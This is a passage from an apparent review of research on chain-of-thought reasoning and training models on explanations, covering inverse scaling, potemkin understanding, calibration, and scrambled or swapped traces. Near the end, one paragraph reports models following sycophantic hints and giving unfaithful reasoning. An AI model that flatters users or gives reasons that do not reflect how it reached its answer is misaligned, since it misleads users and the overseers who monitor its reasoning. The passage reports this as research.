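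One explanation is that errors accumulate. If a chain has n steps, each correct with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step chain succeeds about 61% of the time and a 200-step chain about 13%. The formula is too pessimistic, because real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it shows why there may be a best length. Splitting a problem into smaller steps makes each one easier, but past some point the extra steps add more risk than they remove. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues developed this account and found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes more of the problem to the limited capacity of the mechanism a model uses to look back at earlier text.

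The same paper cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones. The extra reasoning may not have caused the mistakes, because hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers.

Tests from 2026 mostly find that the value of extra reasoning depends on the task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested models that operate a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at its low reasoning setting. The medium setting took twice as long and scored the same, and the high setting added 0.2 points. The low setting's score left little room for improvement, and extra reasoning helped more on a harder set of tasks.

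*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did worse on simple operations with letters and words when reasoning was on than when it was off, if the prompt contained one example. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning sometimes made no difference. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that longer reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant in context, but hurt on some trick questions where their first response had been right.

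*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story know or intend. Accuracy was highest with a moderate amount of reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, the models often started from an option and looked for reasons to justify it. They did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to an option. So when a model can see the options, it can write its reasoning first and still be justifying an answer it started from.

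### Tasks where reasoning makes answers worse

People, too, sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words, and Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used that to predict where models would. Lombrozo was one of the researchers. They took six tasks from psychology in which deliberating or explaining hurts people, and gave larger versions of them to language models. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show how mixed the outcome was:

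| Task | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters fits the pattern of 15 others | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out a face from five similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, two of which break the rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Notice that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge how much water makes two tilted cups spill together | 38% | 40% |
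| Choose the best of four apartments, when one is clearly better | 80% | 87% |

In the letter task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters, and people can often tell which strings follow the rules without being able to say why. Most of the other models also did worse with a chain of thought, but by less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94% by answering directly. This is the largest drop on the letter task, but it compares two different models because the researchers couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

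In the face task, all the candidates fitted the same description, so describing a face in words didn't help to pick it out. All six models that could process images scored lower with a chain of thought, although one model's drop could have been due to chance.

The vehicle task is adapted from work by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder in which people who had to explain examples kept relying on a rule despite its exceptions. One feature of each vehicle predicted the label 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified it exactly. The model guessed each label, learned whether it was right, and went through the list again until it made no mistakes. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had every label right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it was still getting about eight out of ten after 15 rounds, which is what the rule alone would give, even though the correct labels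 were in its prompt the whole time. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers told models to match the licence plates, so models could use the right strategy with a chain of thought but were less likely to choose it on their own.

The other three tasks suggest that a chain of thought makes a model do worse only when the model shares the limitation that causes trouble for people. The people in the original contradiction study had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. Models can also refer back to every fact about an apartment, while people have to rely on memory. In the cup task, people do best by imagining the movement, which a model probably can't do with or without a chain of thought.

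Liu and colleagues chose these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. But they show that the failures are somewhat predictable. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, and none had an average loss as large as the one on these six tasks.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and about 80% when it was code. In its chains of thought, the model often reached the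 simple answer and then went back to the distraction, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3 was harder to distract, but questions that looked familiar misled it. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant material to these questions made o3 more accurate, probably because the puzzles became harder to recognise.

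Another task was to predict students' grades from real data. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Stress had only a weak effect on grades in this data, even though it is easy to write a convincing explanation of how it affects them. Including a few students with their actual grades in the prompt largely fixed the problem.

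Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways: they asked the model for a set amount, or they collected five replies to the same question and ranked them by length. Ranking replies to the same question rules out differences in difficulty, but a reply may be long because the model has already gone wrong. Accuracy often fell more steeply with length under this second method. On counting questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% when its replies were ranked by length, but showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount. On logic puzzles, all the models they examined closely did worse in their longer replies, while the results with a set amount were mixed. Claude Opus 4 did worse at counting with longer reasoning under both methods, which is better evidence that the length itself does harm.

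These results don't contradict the large gains in mathematics, because longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. The models tested were released in 2025 or earlier. The 2026 tests suggest the general pattern has persisted, though none of them included these tasks.

### Does a good explanation show that a model can use a concept?

A correct explanation might be evidence that a model understands the subject, even when writing it doesn't improve the model's answer. Teachers make that inference about students. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the inference is valid for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and also write incorrect haikus.

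An interpretation of a concept labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. A set of questions about the concept is a keystone if any human who answers them all correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model may interpret the concept in a way no human could, so it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then recognises that its words don't rhyme.

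They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

- In classification, it judged whether an example fitted the concept, and was wrong about 28% of the time.
- In generation, it produced an example that met certain conditions, and failed 40% of the time.
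- In editing, it changed something so that it did or didn't fit, and also failed 40% of the time.

The paper gives the classification figure as 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, which was no better than average.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic objects that doubling makes the results look worse and that some of the material came from a Reddit thread about overreacting. (The critic also halves the generation and editing figures, which according to the paper had not been doubled.) The main objection is that nobody gave the test to people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not prove understanding in humans either. The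 1989 physics study supports this objection, since its weaker students had stated Newton's laws as well as the stronger ones. Still, the critic doubts that people who could define these concepts would fail as often as the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Passing this test predicted further success only modestly better than a correct definition alone. The study has no human results, so it can't show that the gap between defining and using a concept is unique to machines. It does show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use the concept, and that finding matters more to someone relying on them.

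The researchers also tested whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. They had each model produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But when o3-mini had to write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them and grade the answers, about a third of the grades were not what they should have been. Even a consistent model can be wrong, like the pupils who thought that the heart cleans the blood. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently when generating and judging also reproduced more of a set of known clinical mistakes, even after allowing for their general ability.

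No one seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin test on 2026 models. The closest substitute is *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which compares how well models state what a character knows with how well they use that information to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of stories, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 points across models. A Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second set, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at stating. Some interventions recovered part of the lost accuracy, so at least some of the failures were not due to missing ability.

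*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests whether reasoning models can infer a rule from examples and apply it repeatedly. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy, 63%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the previous generation. Models often applied a rule correctly to some questions and not to others, so they did not simply either grasp a rule or miss it.

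## Does training on explanations make a model more reliable?

Fine-tuning on explanations can have a lasting effect because, unlike a chain of thought, it changes the model's weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example is a question x with its correct answer y, and training raises the probability p(y | x). To train on explanations, the developer adds a rationale r to every example. A larger "teacher" model usually writes the rationales, since thousands of human-written ones would be expensive.

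The rationale can go before the answer, go after it, or form a separate task, in which the model practises answering on some examples and explaining on others. Each arrangement gives training a different quantity to lower:

| Arrangement | Quantity that training lowers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | −log p(y given x) |
| Rationale first | −log p(r given x) − log p(y given x and r) |
| Answer first | −log p(y given x) − log p(r given x and y) |
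| Separate tasks | −log p(y given x), and separately −log p(r given x) |

The order of explanation and answer in training affects what a test can show. A model trained to write the rationale first will also write one during the test, so a higher score could come from what it learned in training or just from having a chain of thought. A model trained to answer first, or to answer and explain as separate tasks, can be tested without writing a rationale. If it then beats a model trained on answers alone, the explanations must have improved its weights.

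Training on explanations predates today's language models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) mentions work from 2007 in which people marked the passages that supported each label, and a program that classified opinions improved when it trained on the marks. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a set of human-written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Training a model to give its answer and then explain it did not change its accuracy. *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), by Hsieh and colleagues, treated answering and explaining as separate tasks, and reported that small models trained this way outperformed larger ones while using less training data. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes the best place for the explanation as unsettled.

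### Eighteen tasks, one small model

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model to write a rationale before its answer with training it on answers alone, across 18 datasets. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, separately on 20,000 examples from each dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales by solving the questions, and only those that reached the correct answer were kept.

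Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. They raised it by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four mathematics datasets, including 51 points on GSM8K, and also helped with two sets of school science questions. Some of the losses were trivial, such as 0.2 points on judging whether customer reviews were positive, but others were larger, such as 9 points on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing.

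Zhu and colleagues read 100 cases where the rationale-trained model was wrong and the answer-only model was right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 23 it restated the question, and in 18 it missed the point. One question said that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because one of them wakes up late, and asked who wakes up late. The model wrote that "the other person" wakes up late and chose Hunter. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two cases, so the model mostly followed its own bad explanations.

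On three datasets where rationales had lowered accuracy, the researchers also replaced them with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to the answer-only level, so the harm came from the rationales' content rather than their length.

#### Calibration

Accuracy is only part of reliability, because a model that is often wrong is less dangerous if it is unsure when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured each model's confidence by having it answer every question ten times. If seven of the ten answers agreed, that answer became the model's final one, with a confidence of 0.7.

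Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far confidence is from accuracy. The method sorts N answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |Acc(Bₘ) − Conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
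|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin. (The gap in the bottom bin runs the other way, but ECE counts both directions as error.)

Training with rationales gave better calibration than training on answers alone on 12 of the 18 datasets. The difference was largest in mathematics. On GSM8K, the model trained on answers alone had an expected calibration error of 0.58, and the model trained with rationales had 0.04. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.18 when answering directly and 0.08 when prompted to reason, so training on answers alone made its calibration much worse.

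Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on answers alone makes a model overconfident because, once it gets a training question right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more certain of the answer. Including a rationale would reduce this pressure, because the answer is then only a small part of the text the model has to predict.

But much of the improvement in calibration probably reflects the improvement in accuracy. If a model gives the same answer all ten times and is right about 10% of the questions, its ECE is 0.9. If its accuracy rises to 60% and it stays just as certain, its ECE drops to 0.4. Across the datasets, the gain in calibration was roughly 0.75 times the gain in accuracy plus 0.05, with a correlation of 0.97. The extra 0.05 means that calibration tended to improve slightly even where accuracy didn't. On that line, rationales make calibration worse only when they lower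 accuracy by more than about 6 points.

#### Is difficulty the reason?

Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to task difficulty. One of their measures of difficulty was the answer-only model's accuracy, and rationales helped most where it was low (a correlation of 0.93 between difficulty and gain). Their fitted line implies that rationales stop helping once answer-only accuracy reaches about 84%, assuming the printed formula is missing a minus sign before the accuracy term.

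That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculate the gain by subtracting answer-only accuracy from rationale-trained accuracy, so a low answer-only score almost automatically produces a large gain. Another measure, the length of the rationales that the untrained LLaMA-2 wrote, doesn't have this problem and gave a correlation of 0.71. But when they used the length of GPT-3.5's rationales instead, the correlation disappeared. The gain may depend on how many consecutive steps a question needs rather than on its general difficulty. The largest gains by far were on the mathematics datasets, the same pattern that Sprague and colleagues found when models were only prompted to reason.

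The results were similar for a few other models with up to 13 billion weights, and when stronger models wrote the rationales.

### A task where explanations always helped

Shah, Cogill and colleagues at Amazon (2025) got a much more favourable result in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to rate replies in conversations on how natural, comprehensive and relevant they were. Training on ratings with explanations worked better than training on ratings alone in all 18 comparisons, which covered the three qualities in each of six collections of conversations.

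The ratings and explanations came from three other language models. Each rated every conversation under four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the 12 ratings and had a model merge the 12 explanations into one. After one pass through 10,000 training examples, explanations had lowered the average squared error of the ratings by about 22%. The exception was naturalness in one set of question-and-answer conversations, where squared error stayed the same and absolute error rose slightly. (The count of 18 out of 18 uses the models' test loss.)

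The benefit mostly carried over to conversations from other collections. When the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested its naturalness ratings on another, explanations reduced the squared error in 27 of 30 pairings. Explanations also reduced the error on 500 conversations rated by human experts, so the models weren't just learning to imitate other models' quirks.

Shah and colleagues then cut the explanations to different lengths and found that 25 to 50 words gave most of the benefit. The explanations tended to open with an overall verdict, so a model trained on the first 25 words still saw the most important part. Jumbled words from the explanations also helped somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning.

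Explanations helped every time at Amazon but hurt on 11 of 18 datasets in the other study, partly because the tasks differ. Rating a conversation means weighing several considerations. A bare rating of 3 out of 5 contains very little information, while an explanation that names those considerations, such as repetitive phrasing or a mismatch in tone, shows the model what the rating is based on. By contrast, deciding whether a review is positive is already easy for a model trained on labels alone.

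The measures also differ, because Zhu and colleagues counted right and wrong answers, while test loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct one. If two models both choose the wrong rating, but one gives the right rating a probability of 10% and the other 1%, their losses on that example are 2.3 and 4.6. A model's test loss can therefore fall because it is less overconfident, even if its accuracy stays the same. The Amazon models trained on ratings alone often began to do worse on the test set after the first pass through the data, a usual sign of overfitting, while those trained with explanations didn't. Part of the Amazon result may therefore be better calibration, which Zhu and colleagues also saw on most of their datasets.

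The Amazon paper doesn't state whether the model gave its rating before or after the explanation. If the rating came first, the gains come from what the model learned in training. If the explanation came first, some of the gains could come from the model using it as a chain of thought.

### Learning from explanations without writing them

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested this more cleanly by comparing all the arrangements on the same data. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and identifying the stance a text takes, and had a large model write about 250,000 rationales. They then fine-tuned models of several sizes from the Qwen1.5 family. These are the average scores on five tasks, with model size in billions of weights:

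| Training | Output during the test | 0.5 | 7 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Answer | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale first | Rationale, then answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Answer first | Answer | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, all tokens pooled | Answer | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, equal weight | Answer | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Most ways of adding explanations made the models worse. Only one consistently beat training on answers alone, and it treated answering and explaining as separate tasks with equal weight. The usual loss averages over every token in a batch, so if an answer is one token long and its rationale is 99, the answer gets 1% of the weight and the model learns mainly to write rationales. Shi and colleagues instead averaged the loss over the answer tokens and the rationale tokens separately, then added the two averages.

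The models trained with equal weight answered immediately in this test, so their advantage is evidence that explanations can teach a model something lasting. They did worse when they wrote a rationale first. The smallest model's score fell from 77.0 to 65.5, and the largest model's from 91.8 to 88.1. Shi and colleagues found that when the 7-billion-weight model went wrong only when it reasoned, most of the errors were misreadings of the text rather than faulty logic. Going through a whole passage gives a model more chances to misread something that doesn't matter to the answer.

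They also tested transfer by training models on all tasks but one and testing them on the one left out. Across four tasks tested this way, training on answers alone raised the smallest model's score by an average of 12.5 points, and adding rationales raised it by another 8.1. For the 7-billion-weight model, the gains were 11.2 and 1.1. The paper emphasises that this model, after training with rationales, beat an untrained model ten times its size on two of the tasks. On one of those two, it also did so after training on answers alone. So explanations improved transfer, but most of the 7-billion-weight model's improvement came from practice on related tasks.

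### When a good rationale makes predictions worse

An accurate explanation can still be bad training material, as one study of medical records shows. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights to predict whether a person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. The average record held about 18 facts, such as a stroke at 73 or a low score on a cognitive test.

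Each model's score is how often it gives a higher risk to a random person who was later diagnosed than to a random person who wasn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across hundreds of combinations of settings, models trained on answers alone averaged 0.734, and models trained with the rationale first averaged about 0.60. Using ten times as much training data didn't close the gap.

The rationales themselves seemed fine. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for accuracy and for sticking to the record. When the researchers put five similar worked examples in the prompt of an untrained model, its average score rose from 0.55 to 0.65. What made the difference in training was the order:

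| Model | Answer only | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Su and colleagues think the trouble arises because the teacher model knew each person's outcome when it wrote the rationale. A rationale might therefore end by concluding that a diagnosis within five years is likely. A model trained on that text can predict the outcome from the rationale's last line and learn little about predicting it from the record. In the test, the model has to write the rationale without knowing the outcome, and it then bases its prediction on what it wrote.

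The errors fit this account. The best rationale-first model raised 86 false alarms among 853 people, compared with 26 for the best answer-only model. It often treated smoking, high weight or weak cognitive scores as sufficient evidence of dementia. Those factors belong in a sensible explanation of why someone developed it, but many people who never develop it have them too. Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake when it reasoned for longer about students' grades, by giving more weight to stress.

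Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, because in the study of 18 datasets GPT-3.5 had to solve each question without seeing the answer, and its rationales still lowered accuracy on most datasets. Putting the answer first doesn't reliably fix the problem either, since it did worse than training on answers alone in the Chinese study. The dementia result comes from a single population. A smaller check on heart disease and stroke went the same way, with scores of 0.669 for answer-only training and 0.632 for rationale-first training, but it compared only those two methods.

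The comparison changes if a model has to give a reason before each decision, perhaps because a regulator requires one. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), four models trained only on labels lost between 5.5 and 9.4 points when researchers prompted them to write a rationale before answering. Training with reasoning gave better accuracy than training on labels for three of the four models and was competitive for the fourth. A developer who needs explanations is probably better off training the model to write them.

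### Resistance to misleading cues

Explanations might also stop a model from relying on the wrong evidence. For example, if nearly all the positive film reviews in a training set happen to be long, a model trained only on labels could learn to treat length as a sign of approval. Training on rationales that mention the acting and the plot could teach the model to attend to those instead.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, found that training models on explanations made them less likely to be misled by such cues. In an earlier study, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022) trained models of six sizes to give human-written rationales with their answers, then tested them on examples where relying on a misleading cue would produce the wrong answer. Training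 with rationales made models more resistant to these cues in some cases and less resistant in others, and they warn against assuming that a model that explains itself is more trustworthy.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) suggests why the protection may be uneven. In its experiment, models trained on arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, with solutions that wrote out the subtraction and then the product. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the subtraction gives. The models learned to write the steps, but they relied on them less when a shortcut like this was available.

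Users can also sway models that write out their reasoning. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints 45.5% of the time when the hints appealed to their tendency to please the user. The experiment didn't compare models trained with and without explanations, so it can't show whether training on explanations reduced the problem. The amount of reasoning may not matter much. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained to reason more briefly were no more likely to agree with users than before that training.

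### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model tested had 32 billion. Model size clearly matters, but its effect depends on what the model writes during the test.

When models answered immediately, the advantage of training on explanations shrank as the models got larger. On the tasks the models had trained for, Shi and colleagues' best method added 3.6 points at 0.5 billion weights and 0.4 points at 32 billion. When models reason during the test, the advantage tends to grow with size. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off, then trained smaller models on each set of replies. On general multiple-choice questions, the smallest model scored 6 points lower when trained on the replies with reasoning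 than on those without, while the 14-billion-weight model scored 8 points higher. On open-ended mathematics, both scored higher with reasoning, by 5 and 21 points respectively.

These gains took much more computing, because the reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary reply. With the same amount of computing for training, a larger model trained on ordinary replies usually did at least as well. Boizard and colleagues found that including reasoning in only a quarter to a half of the training examples gave most of the benefit. They also found that models trained on reasoning about mathematics alone were less reliable outside that subject. On general open-ended tasks, these models scored lower than models trained on ordinary replies to the same problems, by 24 points at the smallest size and 2 at the largest.

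The 40-point gains in mathematics are unlikely to recur with current models. LLaMA-2-7B was poor at arithmetic when it had to answer at once, and training on rationales taught it to work in steps, which reasoning models already do before fine-tuning. The losses are harder to predict for current models. In the Chinese study, the loss from writing the rationale before the answer shrank from 11.5 points to 3.7 as models grew, so a much larger model might have none. But Qwen3-8B, which is built for reasoning, did worse on the dementia task than the older Qwen2.5-7B when both were trained to write the rationale first.

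If a current model already reasons, fine-tuning it on answers alone may remove that ability, which the older models in these experiments never had. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning could suppress the reasoning that models with 8 and 14 billion weights normally write, even while their scores on the new subject improved. Methods that took the reasoning into account, such as excluding the reasoning section from the training loss, largely prevented this.

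## Is it the content of the explanation that helps?

If explanations improve a model because it learns from their content, training on nonsense should not help. Researchers have tested this by replacing explanations with random words, scrambled sentences, worked steps from other problems, and false statements. Models sometimes improved anyway, and in one experiment the nonsense worked better than correct explanations.

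Explanations might help for several reasons, and more than one could be true. The extra computation that comes with writing tokens before the answer might help, whatever those tokens are. Having to predict explanations as well as labels may also regularise the model, that is, make it less able to memorise the labels in its training examples. The model could also pick up word associations, such as a link between "repetitive" and low ratings, without following any argument. Or it could learn the reasoning and apply it to new cases.

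In their pure forms, these accounts make different predictions:

| If explanations help through | Unrelated text instead | Their own words, scrambled | Fluent but wrong explanations | Model that answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Helps | Help | Help | Gains nothing |
| Regularisation | Helps | Help | Help | Gains |
| Word associations | Doesn't help | Help | Help if the key words are right | Gains |
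| Their reasoning | Doesn't help | Help little | Do harm | May gain |

### Random and scrambled words

Shah and colleagues, who found that explanations helped in all 18 of their comparisons, also trained models to rate naturalness with random words in place of the explanations. Some models got words from a dictionary, and others got words from the real explanations, excluding common ones such as "the". In a stricter version, the words came only from explanations of the same rating, so a conversation rated 2 was paired with words from the explanations of other conversations rated 2.

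Dictionary words helped little, and on three of the test sets they did about as well as ratings alone or slightly worse. Words from real explanations consistently beat ratings alone and worked better when they matched the rating. The real explanations did best, cutting the squared error from 0.0175 to 0.0117 on the conversations rated by human experts.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as regularisation, much as adding noise to training images can improve a vision model. That would fit the reduced overfitting in their main experiment. But dictionary words are noise too, so they should have worked about as well. The timing also fits less well, because the researchers measured the effect of random words after one pass through the data, and models trained on ratings alone typically began to overfit only after that.

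Word associations fit the ranking better. They would also explain why the models learned about as much from text about the rater's confidence as from text about why the rating was right, since the two kinds of text share much of their vocabulary. Real explanations may have done best because they were coherent, or just because, unlike the random draws, they contained words about the particular conversation.

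Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, removed that difference by scrambling each explanation and leaving it attached to its own question. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The explanation, that bodybuilders are usually stronger, became a jumble of the same words. The researchers trained three small models on questions like this. For GPT-2, average accuracy across three sets of questions was 60.8% after training on answers alone, and changed as follows with explanations:

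| Explanation | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.7% | 70.7% |
| Scrambled | 36.4% | 70.1% |

A model trained to answer before writing a jumbled explanation kept nearly all the benefit, since it didn't have to base its answer on the jumble, as a model trained to write the jumble first does. Extra computation can't explain this result, because the model wrote nothing before its answer. A few key words, which the researchers chose by estimating how much each one affected the answer, worked as well as the full explanation and worked in any order. So word associations seem to be enough for easy questions and small models.

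Extra computation may still account for some of the benefit. When GPT-2 wrote meaningless tokens before its answer, about 11 of them improved its accuracy, but adding more didn't improve it further, and no number of them helped as much as real explanations.

Training models to explain after they answer doesn't always help, though. On the Chinese tasks in the previous section, Shi and colleagues found that models trained this way did worse than models trained on answers alone.

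### Working from the wrong problem

Common-sense questions need little step-by-step reasoning, so a few suggestive words may go a long way. Finding a path through a maze is more demanding. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on mazes drawn on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. For the explanations they used A\*, a standard search procedure, which repeatedly explores whichever known cell has the lowest value of

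f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The record of this search is called a trace, and it shows how A\* found the path.

Some models trained on mazes and paths alone, and others had the correct trace before each path. For a third group, the researchers swapped the traces around, so that each maze came with the search of a different maze, followed by the right path. These are the percentages of mazes solved after training on 500,000 examples:

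| Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Unfamiliar, with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Unfamiliar, open and cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The advantage of swapped traces was larger when the models trained on a less orderly kind of maze. After that training, the model with swapped traces solved 95% of unfamiliar cave-like mazes, compared with 62% for the model with correct traces. A repeat with different starting weights gave 88% and 66%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was a valid search of the maze they were given.

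A trace of another maze contains no information about the right path, so word associations and reasoning can't easily explain these gains, but extra computation or regularisation could. Mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using only one kind, and Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces need to be consistent rather than correct.

The result looks different in a model that had already learned language. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mazes with the traces written out in English. On mazes with long corridors it solved 78% after training on paths alone, 99% with correct traces and 77% with swapped ones. On cave-like mazes the figures were 62%, 53% and 38%. Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as largely consistent with their other results, because the model with swapped traces solved far more mazes than it had before fine-tuning. But so did the model trained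 on paths alone, so the swapped traces added nothing. (They suspect that Qwen had already practised on mazes.)

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, two of whom also worked on the maze study, found no benefit from swapped traces in arithmetic. Their word problems come from a program that can check every step of a solution. One asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about the manatees in it. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on up to 23:

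| Training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Opening 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| Opening 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Working from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Working taken from another problem led to worse scores on familiar problems than no working at all, and left the model close to guessing on the hardest ones. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because the arithmetic wraps around at 23 and zeros are common. Jumbling the opening sentences lowered the score much less, perhaps because it kept the right names and numbers.

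Swapped traces might help with mazes but not here because unrelated tokens give the network more room to calculate but can't carry the result of one step to the next. Long word problems depend heavily on this, and mazes may depend on it less. Neither paper tests that explanation. But Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the working matters for harder problems, even if parts of it can be unreadable.

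### Explanations that are wrong

A false explanation is a better test than a jumbled one of whether the reasoning itself helps, because it can keep the right vocabulary and format. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about a passage. Each explanation had two parts, the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. In the wrong explanations both parts were false, but the final answer was always correct.

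One passage lists the dates of a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on wrong explanations cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia. Overall accuracy, in percent, was:

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct explanations | Wrong explanations |
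|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping events | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
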